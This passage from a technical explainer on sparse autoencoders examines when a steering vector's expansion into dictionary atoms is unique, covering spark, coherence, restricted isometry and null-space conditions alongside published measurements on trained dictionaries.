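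Since μ₁(k) is at most kμ, the condition on μ₁ covers every case that the coherence condition does, and sometimes far more. In Tropp's example, an infinite sequence of atoms, neighbours have a cosine of 1/5, atoms two places apart have a cosine of 1/25, and so on. The coherence condition covers only expansions of at most two atoms. But the cosines between one atom and all the others add up to at most 2 × (1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 0.5, so μ₁(k) stays below 0.5 and the condition on μ₁ holds for every k.

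A single very close pair still violates this condition, because μ₁(1) and μ₁(2) are then both at least 0.82. But the Babel function gives a stronger result if we need only uniqueness and not an algorithm that finds the code. Any p atoms are linearly independent if μ₁(p − 1) < 1. In a dictionary with one pair at cosine −0.82 and all other cosines at most 0.02 in absolute value, μ₁(9) is at most 0.82 + 8 × 0.02 = 0.98, so the spark is at least 11 and every code with up to five atoms is unique. The coherence theorem would guarantee uniqueness only for codes with one atom.

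### The null-space property

The classical recovery method, called ℓ₁ minimisation or basis pursuit, chooses the code whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which linear programming can find efficiently. This code may not be the one with the fewest atoms, so uniqueness is a separate question for this method.

The null-space property of order k is necessary and sufficient for every code on at most k atoms to have a smaller sum of absolute values than any other code for the same vector (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012, *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*). The property holds if, in every non-zero code n with Dn = 0, the k largest absolute values add up to less than half of the total. To see why this is sufficient, let c be a code on a set S of k atoms. Any other code for the same vector has the form c + n. Adding n reduces the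 sum on S by at most n's weight there, meaning the sum of its absolute values on S, and adds all of n's weight outside S. The property guarantees that the weight outside is larger, so c + n has a larger sum than c. Conversely, suppose some n has at least half its weight on S. Then the part of n on S and the negative of the rest are two codes for the same vector, and the code on S doesn't have the smaller sum.

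In the toy dictionary, every null-space code is a multiple of (1, 1, 0, −√2), whose entries have absolute values that sum to 3.41. The largest entry makes up 41% of that sum, which is less than half, so the property holds for one atom. The two largest make up 71%, so it fails for two. For v = d₁ + d₂, the coefficients sum to 2 in the two-atom code and 1.41 in the one-atom code, so ℓ₁ minimisation gives the one-atom code, Canada, as counting atoms did.

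The property at order k implies a spark above 2k, because in a null-space code with at most 2k non-zero entries, the k largest would have at least half the weight. The reverse implication fails, as a larger version of the toy dictionary demonstrates. Take sixteen perpendicular atoms and a seventeenth at equal angles to all of them, so that four times the seventeenth equals the sum of the other sixteen. Then

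4d₁₇ − (d₁ + … + d₇) = d₈ + … + d₁₆

The eight-atom code on the left is the unique sparsest code because the spark is 17. The absolute values of its coefficients add up to 11, while those of the nine-atom code on the right add up to 9, so ℓ₁ minimisation returns the wrong code.

### Approximate codes and restricted isometry

The conditions so far mostly assume that v is exactly a sum of a few atoms. An approximate fit is a harder problem. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, point out that sparse codes are in general unstable when the vector is noisy, and that stability requires a sufficiently sparse code in a dictionary with favourable structure.

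The toy dictionary shows how such instability arises. Consider approximating a unit vector in the plane of d₁ and d₂ with a single atom. The best atom is d₁ when the vector is 22 degrees from d₁, but d₄ when it is 23 degrees away. A one-degree change, which could easily come from using a different sample of prompts, switches the explanation from French to Canada, while the relative error is about 0.38 in both cases.

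The restricted isometry property (RIP) rules out severe cases of this kind. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, define the constant δₖ as the smallest number for which every k-sparse code c satisfies

(1 − δₖ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖c‖²

A small δₖ means that any k atoms behave almost like perpendicular ones. If δ₂ₖ < 1, every k-atom code is unique. If two such codes represent the same vector, their difference n satisfies (1 − δ₂ₖ)‖n‖² ≤ ‖Dn‖² = 0, so n is zero.

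The same argument also works for approximate codes. Suppose c and c′ each have at most k atoms and each fit v with a relative error of at most ε. Then Dc and Dc′ are at most 2ε‖v‖ apart, and therefore

‖c − c′‖ ≤ 2ε‖v‖/√(1 − δ₂ₖ)

With δ₂ₖ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the two codes differ by at most 0.21 times the length of v. If both codes are about as long as v, at most about 2% of the squared weight can move to different atoms, so the explanation can hardly change. With ε = 0.38, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.93, the bound is 0.80, and about a third of the squared weight could move. Even in an excellent dictionary, a cosine of 0.93 therefore leaves much of the explanation undetermined.

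In the toy dictionary with the tilted atom, δ₃ is 0.99985, so 1/√(1 − δ₃) is 81. Exact codes are unique in this dictionary, but a small error in the vector can cause a difference between codes that is 81 times as large. This is why the French-and-legal code and the Canada code can differ so much while producing nearly the same vector.

RIP also supports a guarantee for ℓ₁ minimisation on vectors that are noisy and only nearly sparse. Suppose v is Dc plus an error of length at most η, and let ĉ be the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that fit v to within η. Candès, Eldar and colleagues (2010), in *Compressed Sensing with Coherent and Redundant Dictionaries*, quote the standard result:

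‖ĉ − c‖ ≤ C₀‖c − cₖ‖₁/√k + C₁η

Here cₖ keeps the k largest coefficients of c and sets the rest to zero, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and C₀ and C₁ are constants. The result originally required δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 (about 0.414), and later proofs relaxed this to δ₂ₖ < 0.4652.

The term for the small coefficients can be large. In the earlier example of a contrast that changes three coefficients by 1 and two hundred by 0.05, the code has length 1.87. With k = 3, the two hundred small coefficients add up to 10, so the term is 10/√3, or about 5.8. The bound then allows an error several times larger than the code, which is too loose to be useful. With k = 150 the term falls to 0.22, but the theorem then requires any 300 atoms to be nearly perpendicular.

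For unit-length atoms, δ₂ is exactly the mutual coherence. The pair at −0.82 therefore makes δ₂ₖ at least 0.82 for every k, and the stable-recovery theorem doesn't apply to a dictionary that contains it, even for one-atom codes. The seventeen-atom dictionary has no pair as close as that, and it shows how far apart the conditions can be:

| Condition | What it guarantees | Largest k it covers |
|---|---|---|
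| Spark above 2k | Every exact k-atom code is unique | 8 |
| Null-space property | ℓ₁ minimisation finds every exact k-atom code | 6 |
| Coherence or Babel condition | Same as the null-space property | 2 |
| δ₂ₖ below 0.4652 | Same, and stable under noise | 2 |

The conditions in the lower three rows each imply the spark condition, and the last two also imply the null-space property. Only the spark condition and the null-space property are exact, meaning that when either fails, some k-atom code has a competitor. The coherence, Babel and RIP conditions can fail without causing any ambiguity.

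### Why one bad pair doesn't make most expansions ambiguous

All these theorems guarantee uniqueness for every code of a given size, so one counterexample rules out the guarantee at that size. The toy dictionary has six pairs of atoms. The three pairs made from d₁, d₂ and d₄ span the same plane, so any vector in that plane has more than one two-atom expansion. The other three pairs all include d₃. A vector such as d₁ + d₃ has only one two-atom code, even though the spark theorem guarantees uniqueness only for one-atom codes here.

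Tropp's exact recovery condition can distinguish these cases because it applies to one set of atoms at a time. To check it, we approximate each atom outside the set as closely as possible with the atoms inside it, and add up the absolute values of the coefficients. If the total is below 1 for every outside atom, any code that uses only atoms in the set has a smaller sum of absolute values than every other code for the same vector. The set {d₁, d₃} meets the condition, with totals of 0 for d₂ and 0.71 for d₄, but {d₁, d₂} does not, because its total for d₄ is 1.41.

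For a steering vector with a fifty-atom expansion, this check takes little compute, since it needs one small least-squares fit for each of the other 16,334 atoms. If the expansion passes, it is the only one that ℓ₁ minimisation could return for the vector that those fifty atoms produce. There could still be a code with fewer atoms and larger coefficients, and the check doesn't cover the part of the steering vector that the atoms miss.

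The pair at −0.82 is also less harmful than the loss of the coherence guarantee suggests. If a vector consists of one atom from the pair, replacing that atom with the best multiple of the other leaves a relative error of 0.57, so the two are easy to tell apart. The replacement is harder to notice when the atom is one of many, because the error falls to 0.18 in a sum of ten perpendicular atoms with equal weights and to 0.08 in a sum of fifty. Even then, only one atom in fifty has changed, so the rest of the explanation still holds.

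Most expansions don't involve a given pair. If we choose fifty atoms at random from 16,384, the chance that they include neither member is 99.4%. But the atoms in a steering vector's expansion aren't chosen at random. Nearly opposite atoms may well represent opposite properties, and a vector that contrasts prompts with and without a behaviour would probably involve both. How often this causes trouble depends on how many such pairs a dictionary contains and which vectors people try to expand.

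Simulations also suggest that typical codes are much easier to recover than the theorems imply. For random dictionaries with two atoms per dimension, Candes and Tao's proof covers codes that use up to 0.023% of the atoms. In their experiments, ℓ₁ minimisation recovered codes exactly up to about 17%. With 16,384 atoms, those limits are three atoms and about 2,800. Candes and Tao call their bounds overly pessimistic. Part of the gap arises because the theorem covers every possible code, whereas the experiments tested randomly chosen ones. Both results give little information about trained atoms, which aren't random and may be most alike where their meanings are related.

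### Why nobody can simply check the dictionary

Computing the spark, the null-space constant or δₖ for a trained dictionary may be impractical. Tillmann and Pfetsch prove that computing any of the three is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every matrix unless P = NP. Certifying that δₖ is below a given value is also NP-hard.

Their proof for spark starts from the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. They build a matrix with one column per link, designed so that it has a minimal dependent set of k(k − 1)/2 columns exactly when the network has k such points. A fast method for finding the smallest dependent set of atoms would therefore also solve the network problem.

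NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so RIP may be easier to certify for a particular dictionary, but there is no obvious shortcut. Certifying it for fifty-atom codes would require bounding the behaviour of every set of a hundred atoms, of which there are about 10²⁶³. Refuting it can be far easier, since a single pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.5 is enough to make the stable-recovery theorem inapplicable.

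Engineers avoid the problem by drawing their matrices at random, because random matrices have good RIP constants with very high probability. For a trained dictionary, one practical compromise is to test whether atoms are nearly perpendicular only in the combinations that fire in real data.

### What the ban on negative coefficients changes

SAE codes for activations have no negative entries, and this can make a code unique even without a sparsity requirement. In the toy dictionary, every code for d₁ has the form (1 − t, −t, 0, √2 t). The second entry is negative when t > 0 and the fourth is negative when t < 0, so the only non-negative code is (1, 0, 0, 0). By the same reasoning, d₁ + d₃ has only one non-negative code. But d₁ + d₂ has more than one, because its codes (1 − t, 1 − t, 0, √2 t) are non-negative for every t from 0 to 1.

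Donoho and Tanner, and Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky, among others, have studied non-negative codes. In *Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations*, Ramamurthy, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2013) derive conditions under which such a code is unique without any sparsity requirement. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) proves that for large random matrices of zeros and ones, a sparse non-negative code is almost certainly the only non-negative one, even if it uses a fixed, sufficiently small fraction of the atoms.

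The columns of a matrix of zeros and ones all lie on the same side of some plane through the origin, so no non-negative combination of them can sum to zero. SAE dictionaries may lack this advantage. If a non-negative combination of atoms did sum to zero, we could add its weights to any non-negative code and get another code for the same vector, so no code would be unique without a sparsity limit. With seven random directions per dimension, the atoms almost certainly surround the origin, and such a combination exists. A trained dictionary may differ, and a single linear program can determine whether all its atoms lie on one side.

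Steering vectors don't get this benefit directly, because their codes generally have entries of both signs, but some of the signs may be known. For example, if a latent fires only on prompts that show the behaviour, its entry in the difference of mean codes can't be negative. Ramamurthy and colleagues also studied the case where only some coefficients must be non-negative. They found that ℓ₁ minimisation and a greedy algorithm recovered the sparse code better with these constraints than without them.

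### Recovering a vector without recovering its coefficients

Suppose two atoms in a dictionary are identical. A vector equal to that atom could have the code (1, 0), (0, 1) or any mixture of the two, so its coefficients cannot be determined, but all of these codes produce the same vector. Candès and colleagues use this example to argue that coherence matters much less for recovering a vector than for recovering its code.

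Their setting is one where an engineer takes a small number of measurements of an unknown vector f. Among the vectors consistent with the measurements, their method chooses the one whose inner products with the atoms have the smallest sum of absolute values. They prove that the result is close to f if those inner products fall off quickly from the largest to the smallest, even when the dictionary contains identical atoms. (For simplicity, the proof assumes that the atoms form a tight frame, which means that the squared inner products of any vector with the atoms add up to a fixed multiple of its squared length.)

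In one simulation they reconstructed a radar signal of 8,192 samples from 400 random measurements, using a dictionary of about 490,000 highly correlated atoms. The method recovered the signal well. When they searched for a sparse code instead, they couldn't recover the coefficients, but the code they found still reconstructed the signal well.

The theory guarantees little when a vector has large inner products with many atoms, which can happen when a dictionary combines two very different bases. *$\ell^1$-Analysis Minimization and Generalized (Co-)Sparsity* (2017) notes that for highly redundant and coherent dictionaries, this approach falls far short of explaining how well the method works in practice. Like Candès and colleagues, *Can We Allow Linear Dependencies in the Dictionary* (2013) states that low coherence is necessary for recovering a signal's code but not clearly necessary for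 recovering the signal itself.

For causal directions, the researcher already has every entry of v and wants its coefficients, which a coherent dictionary may leave undetermined. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the coefficients are right. If an SAE reconstructs activations accurately, or a reconstructed steering vector steers well, that supports the vector Dc but doesn't favor the code c over other codes that produce nearly the same vector.

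### Uniqueness does not imply existence

These conditions limit a vector to at most one code of a given size, but they don't imply that a given direction has a short expansion. Most vectors have no such code. Tropp proves this by observing that the vectors that are exact combinations of k atoms form a finite collection of k-dimensional subspaces, which together have zero volume in a space of more than k dimensions.

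A dictionary can guarantee that codes are unique even when a direction has no accurate short one. For example, an orthonormal basis of 2,304 atoms has zero coherence and gives every vector a unique code, so it passes every uniqueness test perfectly. Yet the fifty atoms that best fit a random direction capture only about 15% of its squared length. A steering vector may do better, depending on where it lies relative to the atoms, which the dictionary's coherence, spark and RIP constants don't describe.

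Enlarging a dictionary can shorten a vector's expansion but make its code no longer unique. With only d₁, d₂ and d₃, the vector d₁ + d₂ needs two atoms and has exactly one code. Adding d₄ lets it be written with one atom, but the two-atom code still works.

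## What has been measured in trained dictionaries

Nobody can check the theory's exact conditions in a dictionary of thousands of atoms, so researchers have measured quantities that are easier to compute, such as the cosines between atoms and how well the codes from two training runs agree. These numbers are hard to interpret alone. A useful comparison is a dictionary of the same size made of random directions, because sparse recovery works well with random matrices.

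### Pairs of atoms

The simplest check is to find each atom's nearest neighbour, the other atom with which it has the largest cosine. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, that cosine is typically about 0.08. A trained dictionary may have far closer pairs. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, note that if a network stores a feature along a curve, an SAE can lower its training loss by covering the curve with many latents, whose atoms then have nearest-neighbour cosines near 1. They plotted these cosines for SAEs trained on language and vision models and found some differences between the two kinds of model. They could not determine whether SAEs use many of their atoms this way in practice.

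This check looks for large positive cosines, so it would miss the Gemma 2 pair at −0.82. For steering vectors, a nearly opposite atom is as good a substitute as a nearly identical one, so the search should use absolute cosines. Barez and colleagues suggest also looking at joint firing, since duplicate latents tend to fire together. Joint firing doesn't help find opposite atoms, which should rarely fire on the same token.

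### Atoms that fire together

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the Babel function over the whole dictionary and over only the atoms that fire on the same input. They trained four standard SAEs and a new design, MP-SAE, on the MNIST handwritten digits, with 1,000 atoms and about ten active per image. A standard encoder chooses all its atoms in one pass. MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, which picks the atom with the largest inner product with the input, subtracts that atom's contribution and repeats the step on the remainder. The remainder is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, so a near-duplicate of that atom has only a small inner product with it.

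The MP-SAE dictionary as a whole was more coherent than the standard ones, but the atoms it chose for any one image were less coherent. Among the standard SAEs, ReLU was the most coherent and TopK the least on both measurements. Costa and colleagues saw the same contrast between MP-SAE and standard SAEs for four vision models, with 25 atoms per dimension. (One passage in their appendix states the reverse, but the main text and the plot caption agree with each other.) High coherence across a whole dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the atoms that fire together are coherent.

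Low coherence among co-active atoms doesn't guarantee unique codes. If two nearly identical atoms never fire on the same input, every set of co-active atoms could look well separated, yet an expansion could use either of the two. Detecting this requires comparing atoms across different co-active sets.

### Approximate restricted isometry

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello make this comparison in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They draw two activations independently, encode both and take the union S of the two codes' supports. The dictionary satisfies the approximate restricted isometry property (aRIP) at level δ if the RIP inequality holds with constant δ for every code supported on any S that can occur.

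With 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time, ordinary RIP covers all of the roughly 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms, whereas aRIP covers only the unions of two supports that occur in the data. These unions are the right sets to test because RIP's uniqueness proof uses only the difference between two codes, which is nonzero only on the union of their supports.

The argument doesn't extend directly to causal directions. Even the difference between two activations has a code on the union of their supports, so ruling out a second code of the same kind would require the inequality to hold on unions of four supports. A difference of means over hundreds of prompts can involve far more atoms.

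To estimate how well a dictionary satisfies aRIP, Nelson and colleagues use the Gram matrix G = DₛᵀDₛ, which holds the inner products between the atoms in S. Its eigenvalues λᵢ are the factors by which D can stretch or shrink the squared length of a code on S, so the δ for that set is the largest distance of any eigenvalue from 1. The score they compute is an average:

score = (1/|S|) Σ (λᵢ − 1)² = tr(G²)/|S| − 1

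For unit-length atoms, this is the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the other atoms in S, averaged over S. Computing the eigenvalues is unnecessary, because the squared length of G times a random Gaussian vector is an unbiased estimate of tr(G²).

Going through all pairs of activations would be too slow, so for each activation Nelson and colleagues take the 2k atoms with the largest encoder outputs before the encoder cuts the list to k. This should select atoms that interact strongly, because the extra k atoms are the ones the encoder came closest to using. But the extra atoms may not form the support of any real activation.

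Because the score is an average, it can be low even when the dictionary has a serious problem. If two of eighty atoms are identical and the rest are perpendicular to every other atom, the score is only 2/80 = 0.025. But the identical pair contributes eigenvalues of 2 and 0, so δ is 1 and codes are ambiguous.

### What random directions would score

The experiments in this study use 768 dimensions and k = 40, so each set has eighty atoms. The squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/768, so summing over the other 79 atoms gives a score of 79/768, or about 0.103. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices, the eigenvalues run from about (1 − √(80/768))² = 0.46 to (1 + √(80/768))² = 1.75. A typical set of eighty random atoms therefore has a δ of about 0.75.

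This is already too high for the classical guarantees. The stable-recovery theorem in the form quoted earlier requires δ₂ₖ to be below 0.4652. Cai and Zhang later raised the limit to 1/√2, about 0.707, and proved that no higher limit works in general. The theorem also requires every set of eighty atoms to meet the limit, and the worst sets have a higher δ than a typical one. In a random dictionary of 4,096 atoms, the Gram matrix of one atom and the 79 most closely aligned with it has an eigenvalue of at least about 2.2, so δ is at least about 1.2.

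Gemma 2 2B has more dimensions, but still too few for the classical guarantee to hold. For fifty-atom codes in a random dictionary of 16,384 atoms, a typical set of a hundred atoms has a δ of about 0.46, but a set built around one atom in the same way has a δ of at least 0.83. The guarantee fails at both sizes even for random dictionaries, so its failure in a trained dictionary isn't a sign that training went wrong.

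Average-case results, which allow rare failures, permit many more active atoms. Donoho and Tanner calculated where ℓ₁ minimisation stops recovering typical codes in a random dictionary. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, their asymptotic formula gives a limit of about 180 active atoms, well above 40.

In one synthetic experiment, Nelson and colleagues generated data from 4,096 random directions, with forty active at a time, and trained several SAEs from different random starting points. To compare two runs, they matched the atoms by cosine similarity and divided the number of active atoms the two codes shared by the number that either code used. This overlap was 0.997 for their best design. That design's aRIP score was 0.102, almost exactly the value for random directions, so a δ of around 0.75 did not visibly reduce the overlap.

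But average-case results assume that the active atoms are a random selection, and real text activates related features together.

### Why agreeing on the dictionary isn't enough

Even if every training run found the same dictionary, the codes could differ. Nelson and colleagues prove this with an example in which the first k atoms are perpendicular and two further atoms lie in the plane of the last two of them:

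(dₖ₋₁ + κdₖ)/√(1 + κ²) and (κdₖ₋₁ + dₖ)/√(1 + κ²), with 0 < κ < 1

All the remaining atoms lie in the span of the first k. If one encoder uses dₖ₋₁ and dₖ, another can use the two further atoms to do the same thing. So for any continuous encoder that uses at most k atoms, a second encoder gives the same reconstructions but different supports on some inputs.

The example is extreme because thousands of atoms have to fit into k dimensions. The second code may also need negative coefficients, which ordinary SAEs forbid. With κ = 0.5, for instance, dₖ₋₁ equals 1.49 times the first of the two further atoms minus 0.75 times the second. The theorem shows that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, but it does not estimate how often codes differ in practice.

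Their second theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree on both. Each SAE must satisfy aRIP with δ below 1 and reconstruct every activation to within an error ε. For each atom, some pair of supports must share only that atom, and the codes on each support must vary in every direction.

The proof first matches supports and then atoms. If a set of activations all use support S in one SAE and support T in the other, the atoms in S and the atoms in T must span nearly the same subspace, because both SAEs reconstruct those activations accurately. If two supports in the first SAE share only atom i, their subspaces meet only along that atom. The matching subspaces in the second SAE must meet along nearly the same line, and aRIP ensures that exactly one atom lies there. Repeating this for each atom matches the two dictionaries up to order and sign, and the codes must then nearly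 agree too. For fixed δ, k and data, the differences in atoms and codes shrink in proportion to ε.

After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help formalise the proofs in Lean, a proof checker, and found that one assumption was too weak. They had assumed that codes vary on each support of one SAE, but the proof requires them to vary among activations that also share a support in the other SAE. The corrected version assumes that the codes on each support fill a region of positive volume, and the conclusion is unchanged.

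The harder condition to meet is the one on ε:

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / [8√k(α + 2)], where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

Here ζ measures how varied the codes on a support are. In the most favourable case, with perpendicular atoms and activations of unit length, δ is 0 and ζ is at most 1. For k = 40, the theorem then requires an error below 0.0066 on every activation. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model have mean squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18, so their typical error is about 0.4, roughly sixty times too large. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that these SAEs have stable codes, though it does give conditions that would.

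### What happened when the atoms were better separated

The main experiments used 768-dimensional activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and from DINOv2, a vision model. Every SAE had 4,096 atoms with 40 active. Nelson and colleagues compared an ordinary TopK SAE with versions that added three changes in succession. The first change, AbsTopK, keeps the 40 coefficients with the largest absolute values and so allows negative ones. The second adds the aRIP score to the training loss. The third replaces the one-pass encoder with one that refines its code in five steps, so that atoms already in the code can suppress others that overlap with them.

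They measured how much the codes overlapped between runs, both for codes from each SAE's own encoder and for codes from orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that picks one atom at a time and refits all the coefficients after each pick. The solver uses only the dictionary, so it tests the dictionary separately from the encoder.

| Activations | SAE | Squared error | aRIP score | Overlap, own encoder | Overlap, solver |
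|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia | AbsTopK with aRIP penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia | Same, five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK with aRIP penalty | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
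| DINOv2 | Same, five-step encoder | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

On Pythia, the penalty lowered the score from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.103 expected of random directions. The root-mean-square cosine among the selected atoms fell from 0.048 to 0.038, compared with 0.036 for random ones. The solver's codes agreed better. Their overlap rose from 0.398 to 0.472, so two runs shared about 26 of their 40 atoms instead of 23. But the SAE's own encoder became less consistent, and its shared atoms fell from about 31 to 28. On DINOv2, overlap rose for both the solver and the encoder.

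Allowing negative coefficients gave the largest improvement on Pythia, raising the encoder's overlap from 0.398 to 0.631. A likely reason is that the pairs of opposite atoms in a TopK SAE give two runs more ways to differ. Better separation of the selected atoms can't have caused the improvement, because the aRIP score stayed at 0.183.

On the synthetic data, the five-step encoder raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.997 and cut the squared error from 0.318 to 0.001. On synthetic data from a more coherent dictionary, it raised the overlap from 0.497 to 0.873. On real activations, it reduced the error, but its overlap fell below that of the plain TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem, since the encoder is expressive enough to reconstruct well.

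Another possible explanation is that real activations have no exact forty-atom code. An error of 0.148 in squared length is a relative error of 0.38. At that accuracy, the stability bound leaves much of a code undetermined even in an excellent dictionary, so a better encoder may be choosing among several codes that fit almost equally well.

The synthetic data support the same conclusion. With the aRIP penalty and the one-pass encoder, the solver's overlap was 0.913 on data from random directions but 0.472 on Pythia, although the aRIP scores were similar (0.101 and 0.114). Poor average separation therefore doesn't explain such a large difference in overlap, though the score can miss a few very close pairs.

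The gains in stability didn't clearly make the SAEs more useful. On SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, all four Pythia versions detected known concepts with accuracies of 0.906 to 0.909. On a test of removing spurious correlations by switching off latents, plain TopK scored highest (0.381), ahead of the version with the aRIP penalty (0.348) and the one with the five-step encoder (0.293). Nelson and colleagues note that this test may favour TopK, because when coefficients can't be negative, a coefficient of zero more clearly means that a concept is absent.

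### Atom Theory and its stability score

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, report much better results. In their Atom Theory, they look for a language model's basic units of representation and grade candidates on two measures. Faithfulness is the share of the variance in activations that the units explain. Stability is a score based on the classical coherence condition for unique K-atom codes, μ < 1/(2K − 1).

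Because a single close pair of units breaks this condition, Hu and colleagues relax it. They define μ_q as the q-quantile of the cosines between all pairs of units, and K_q as the q-quantile of the number of active units per activation. Their stability score q* is the largest q for which μ_q < 1/(2K_q − 1).

In Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, single neurons explained all of the variance but had a stability of 0.5%. The features of existing SAEs explained 48.8% of the variance and had a stability of 68.2%. Hu and colleagues describe that stability as an upper bound because the theorem assumes exact reconstruction. Their own units, from SAEs with the JumpReLU rule, exceeded 99% on both measures.

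The stability score depends heavily on how many units are active. A dictionary of random directions in 2,304 dimensions would score 99.5% if every activation used nine units, but only 37% with fifty. The SAEs that Hu and colleagues trained on different kinds of text had between eight and ten active units on average. A large part of their advantage could therefore come from having fewer active units rather than better-separated ones.

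The high score also doesn't guarantee their conclusion that at least a share q* of activations meets the conditions for uniqueness. The theorem needs every pair of units to be below the limit, including pairs of one active and one inactive unit. Their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B appear to have 36,864 units, with a stability of 99.74%. The remaining 0.26% of pairs comes to about 96 for the average unit, so almost any code has many possible competitors that the score doesn't count.

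The comparison of faithfulness is also uneven. The test activations came from about 20,000 names of people, places and things, each given to the model alone. The existing SAEs were trained on running text, whereas Hu and colleagues trained theirs on activations from these same names. An SAE with more units than activations could reconstruct every activation by storing each one as its own unit. Hu and colleagues found that good reconstruction required more units as the data grew, which memorisation would also produce.

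Some evidence suggests that the SAEs do more than memorise. One unit in Gemma 2 9B fires on "Honolulu", "Mauna Kea" and the names of two former mayors of Honolulu, so it has grouped related names. SAEs with the older ReLU rule explained only 91 to 97% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, with stabilities of 42 to 83%, so this kind of data doesn't produce high scores by itself. A test on names left out of training would help settle this.

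### Why the inner product matters

Coherence depends on how we measure angles, and a language model's outputs don't fix those angles. The model computes its scores for the next token by multiplying the final activation h by a matrix W. If we replace h with Ah and W with A⁻ᵀW, for any invertible matrix A, the scores stay the same:

(A⁻ᵀW)ᵀ(Ah) = Wᵀh

But A can turn perpendicular directions into nearly parallel ones. Hu and colleagues argue that the ordinary inner product is therefore arbitrary, and they extend the argument from the final layer to the earlier ones. They replace it with what they call the atomic inner product:

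⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹v

In one test, the angles between activations for unrelated names clustered well away from 90 degrees under the ordinary inner product. Under the new inner product, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia activations, the distribution was centred on 90 degrees.

This inner product makes any dictionary look better separated. If a dictionary has as many atoms as dimensions and they are linearly independent, they all become perpendicular, even two that were originally 60 degrees apart. The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be perpendicular, but if they have equal lengths under the new inner product, their root-mean-square cosine falls to the lowest value possible for a dictionary of that size, which is 0.019 for 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. The narrow spread of cosines around zero that Hu and colleagues report is therefore partly due to their choice of inner product.

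For exact codes, we can choose whichever inner product gives the strongest guarantee. If A is invertible, Dc = v holds exactly when ADc = Av does, so the original and transformed problems have the same exact codes. A proof of uniqueness for one therefore applies to the other. The transformation changes coherence and δ but not spark or the null-space property.

Approximate codes are different, because the transformation changes which errors are small. Suppose we approximate v = (10, 1) by (10, 0), with a relative error of 0.10. If A divides the first coordinate by ten, the vector becomes (1, 1), its approximation becomes (1, 0), and the relative error rises to 0.71. So a guarantee for codes that fit closely after the transformation may not cover codes that fit a steering vector closely before it. Neither error measure necessarily reflects what the later layers respond to.

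### Forcing atoms apart during training

The aRIP penalty makes training results only slightly worse. On Pythia, it raised the squared error from 0.177 to 0.179. The main drawback was a less consistent encoder, with the average cosine between matched atoms in different runs falling from 0.873 to 0.858.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) changes the language model as well as the dictionary. It first fine-tunes a trained TopK SAE with a penalty on overlap between any two atoms, whether or not they fire together. It then freezes the decoder, inserts the SAE into Gemma 2 2B and fine-tunes the model around it, so that the model learns to work with activations made from these atoms. Both rounds of fine-tuning use a set of mathematics problems. The paper compares three penalty strengths with no penalty and reports that the penalty makes interventions on individual features work better.

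To save computation, each training step applies the penalty to only 1,024 randomly chosen atoms. In a dictionary of 16,384, any given pair would be sampled together about once in 256 steps, so the penalty does little to separate a rare but very close pair. The atoms also can't all become perpendicular to one another, because there are more atoms than dimensions.

Barez and colleagues think low-coherence training of this kind is a promising way to make features uniquely recoverable, but that high coherence is probably unavoidable in ordinary language models because the features are correlated. If so, forcing the atoms apart makes some expansions longer. For example, if a network writes two features along directions 60 degrees apart, each atom in the best-placed perpendicular pair is 15 degrees from its feature, so using a single atom to represent either feature gives a relative error of 0.26.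 An exact expansion needs both atoms, even for a direction that involves only one feature.

Fine-tuning the language model avoids this problem if it shifts the model's features to fit the new atoms. But the dictionary then describes the fine-tuned model, and a steering vector found in the original Gemma 2 2B may not be expressible as a combination of a few dictionary atoms.

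## Finding the expansion: encoders and solvers

A dictionary can contain a good short expansion of a steering vector even when the SAE's encoder returns something different, because the encoder was trained to produce codes for activations in a single pass, and a steering vector isn't an activation. Solvers instead run a new search of the dictionary for each vector. They avoid the encoder's main problems but can fail in other ways, most of which a small example can show.

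### The one-pass encoder

Take four atoms in three dimensions:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, −0.8, 0.6), d₄ = (0, 0, 1)

Suppose d₁ stands for agreement, d₂ for complaint and d₃ for chess. Every activation contains −5d₄ whatever the prompt, and the decoder bias supplies this default component. The encoder subtracts it before taking the inner product with each atom, which amounts to adding a bias of 3 to the chess latent and 5 to the d₄ latent. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero.

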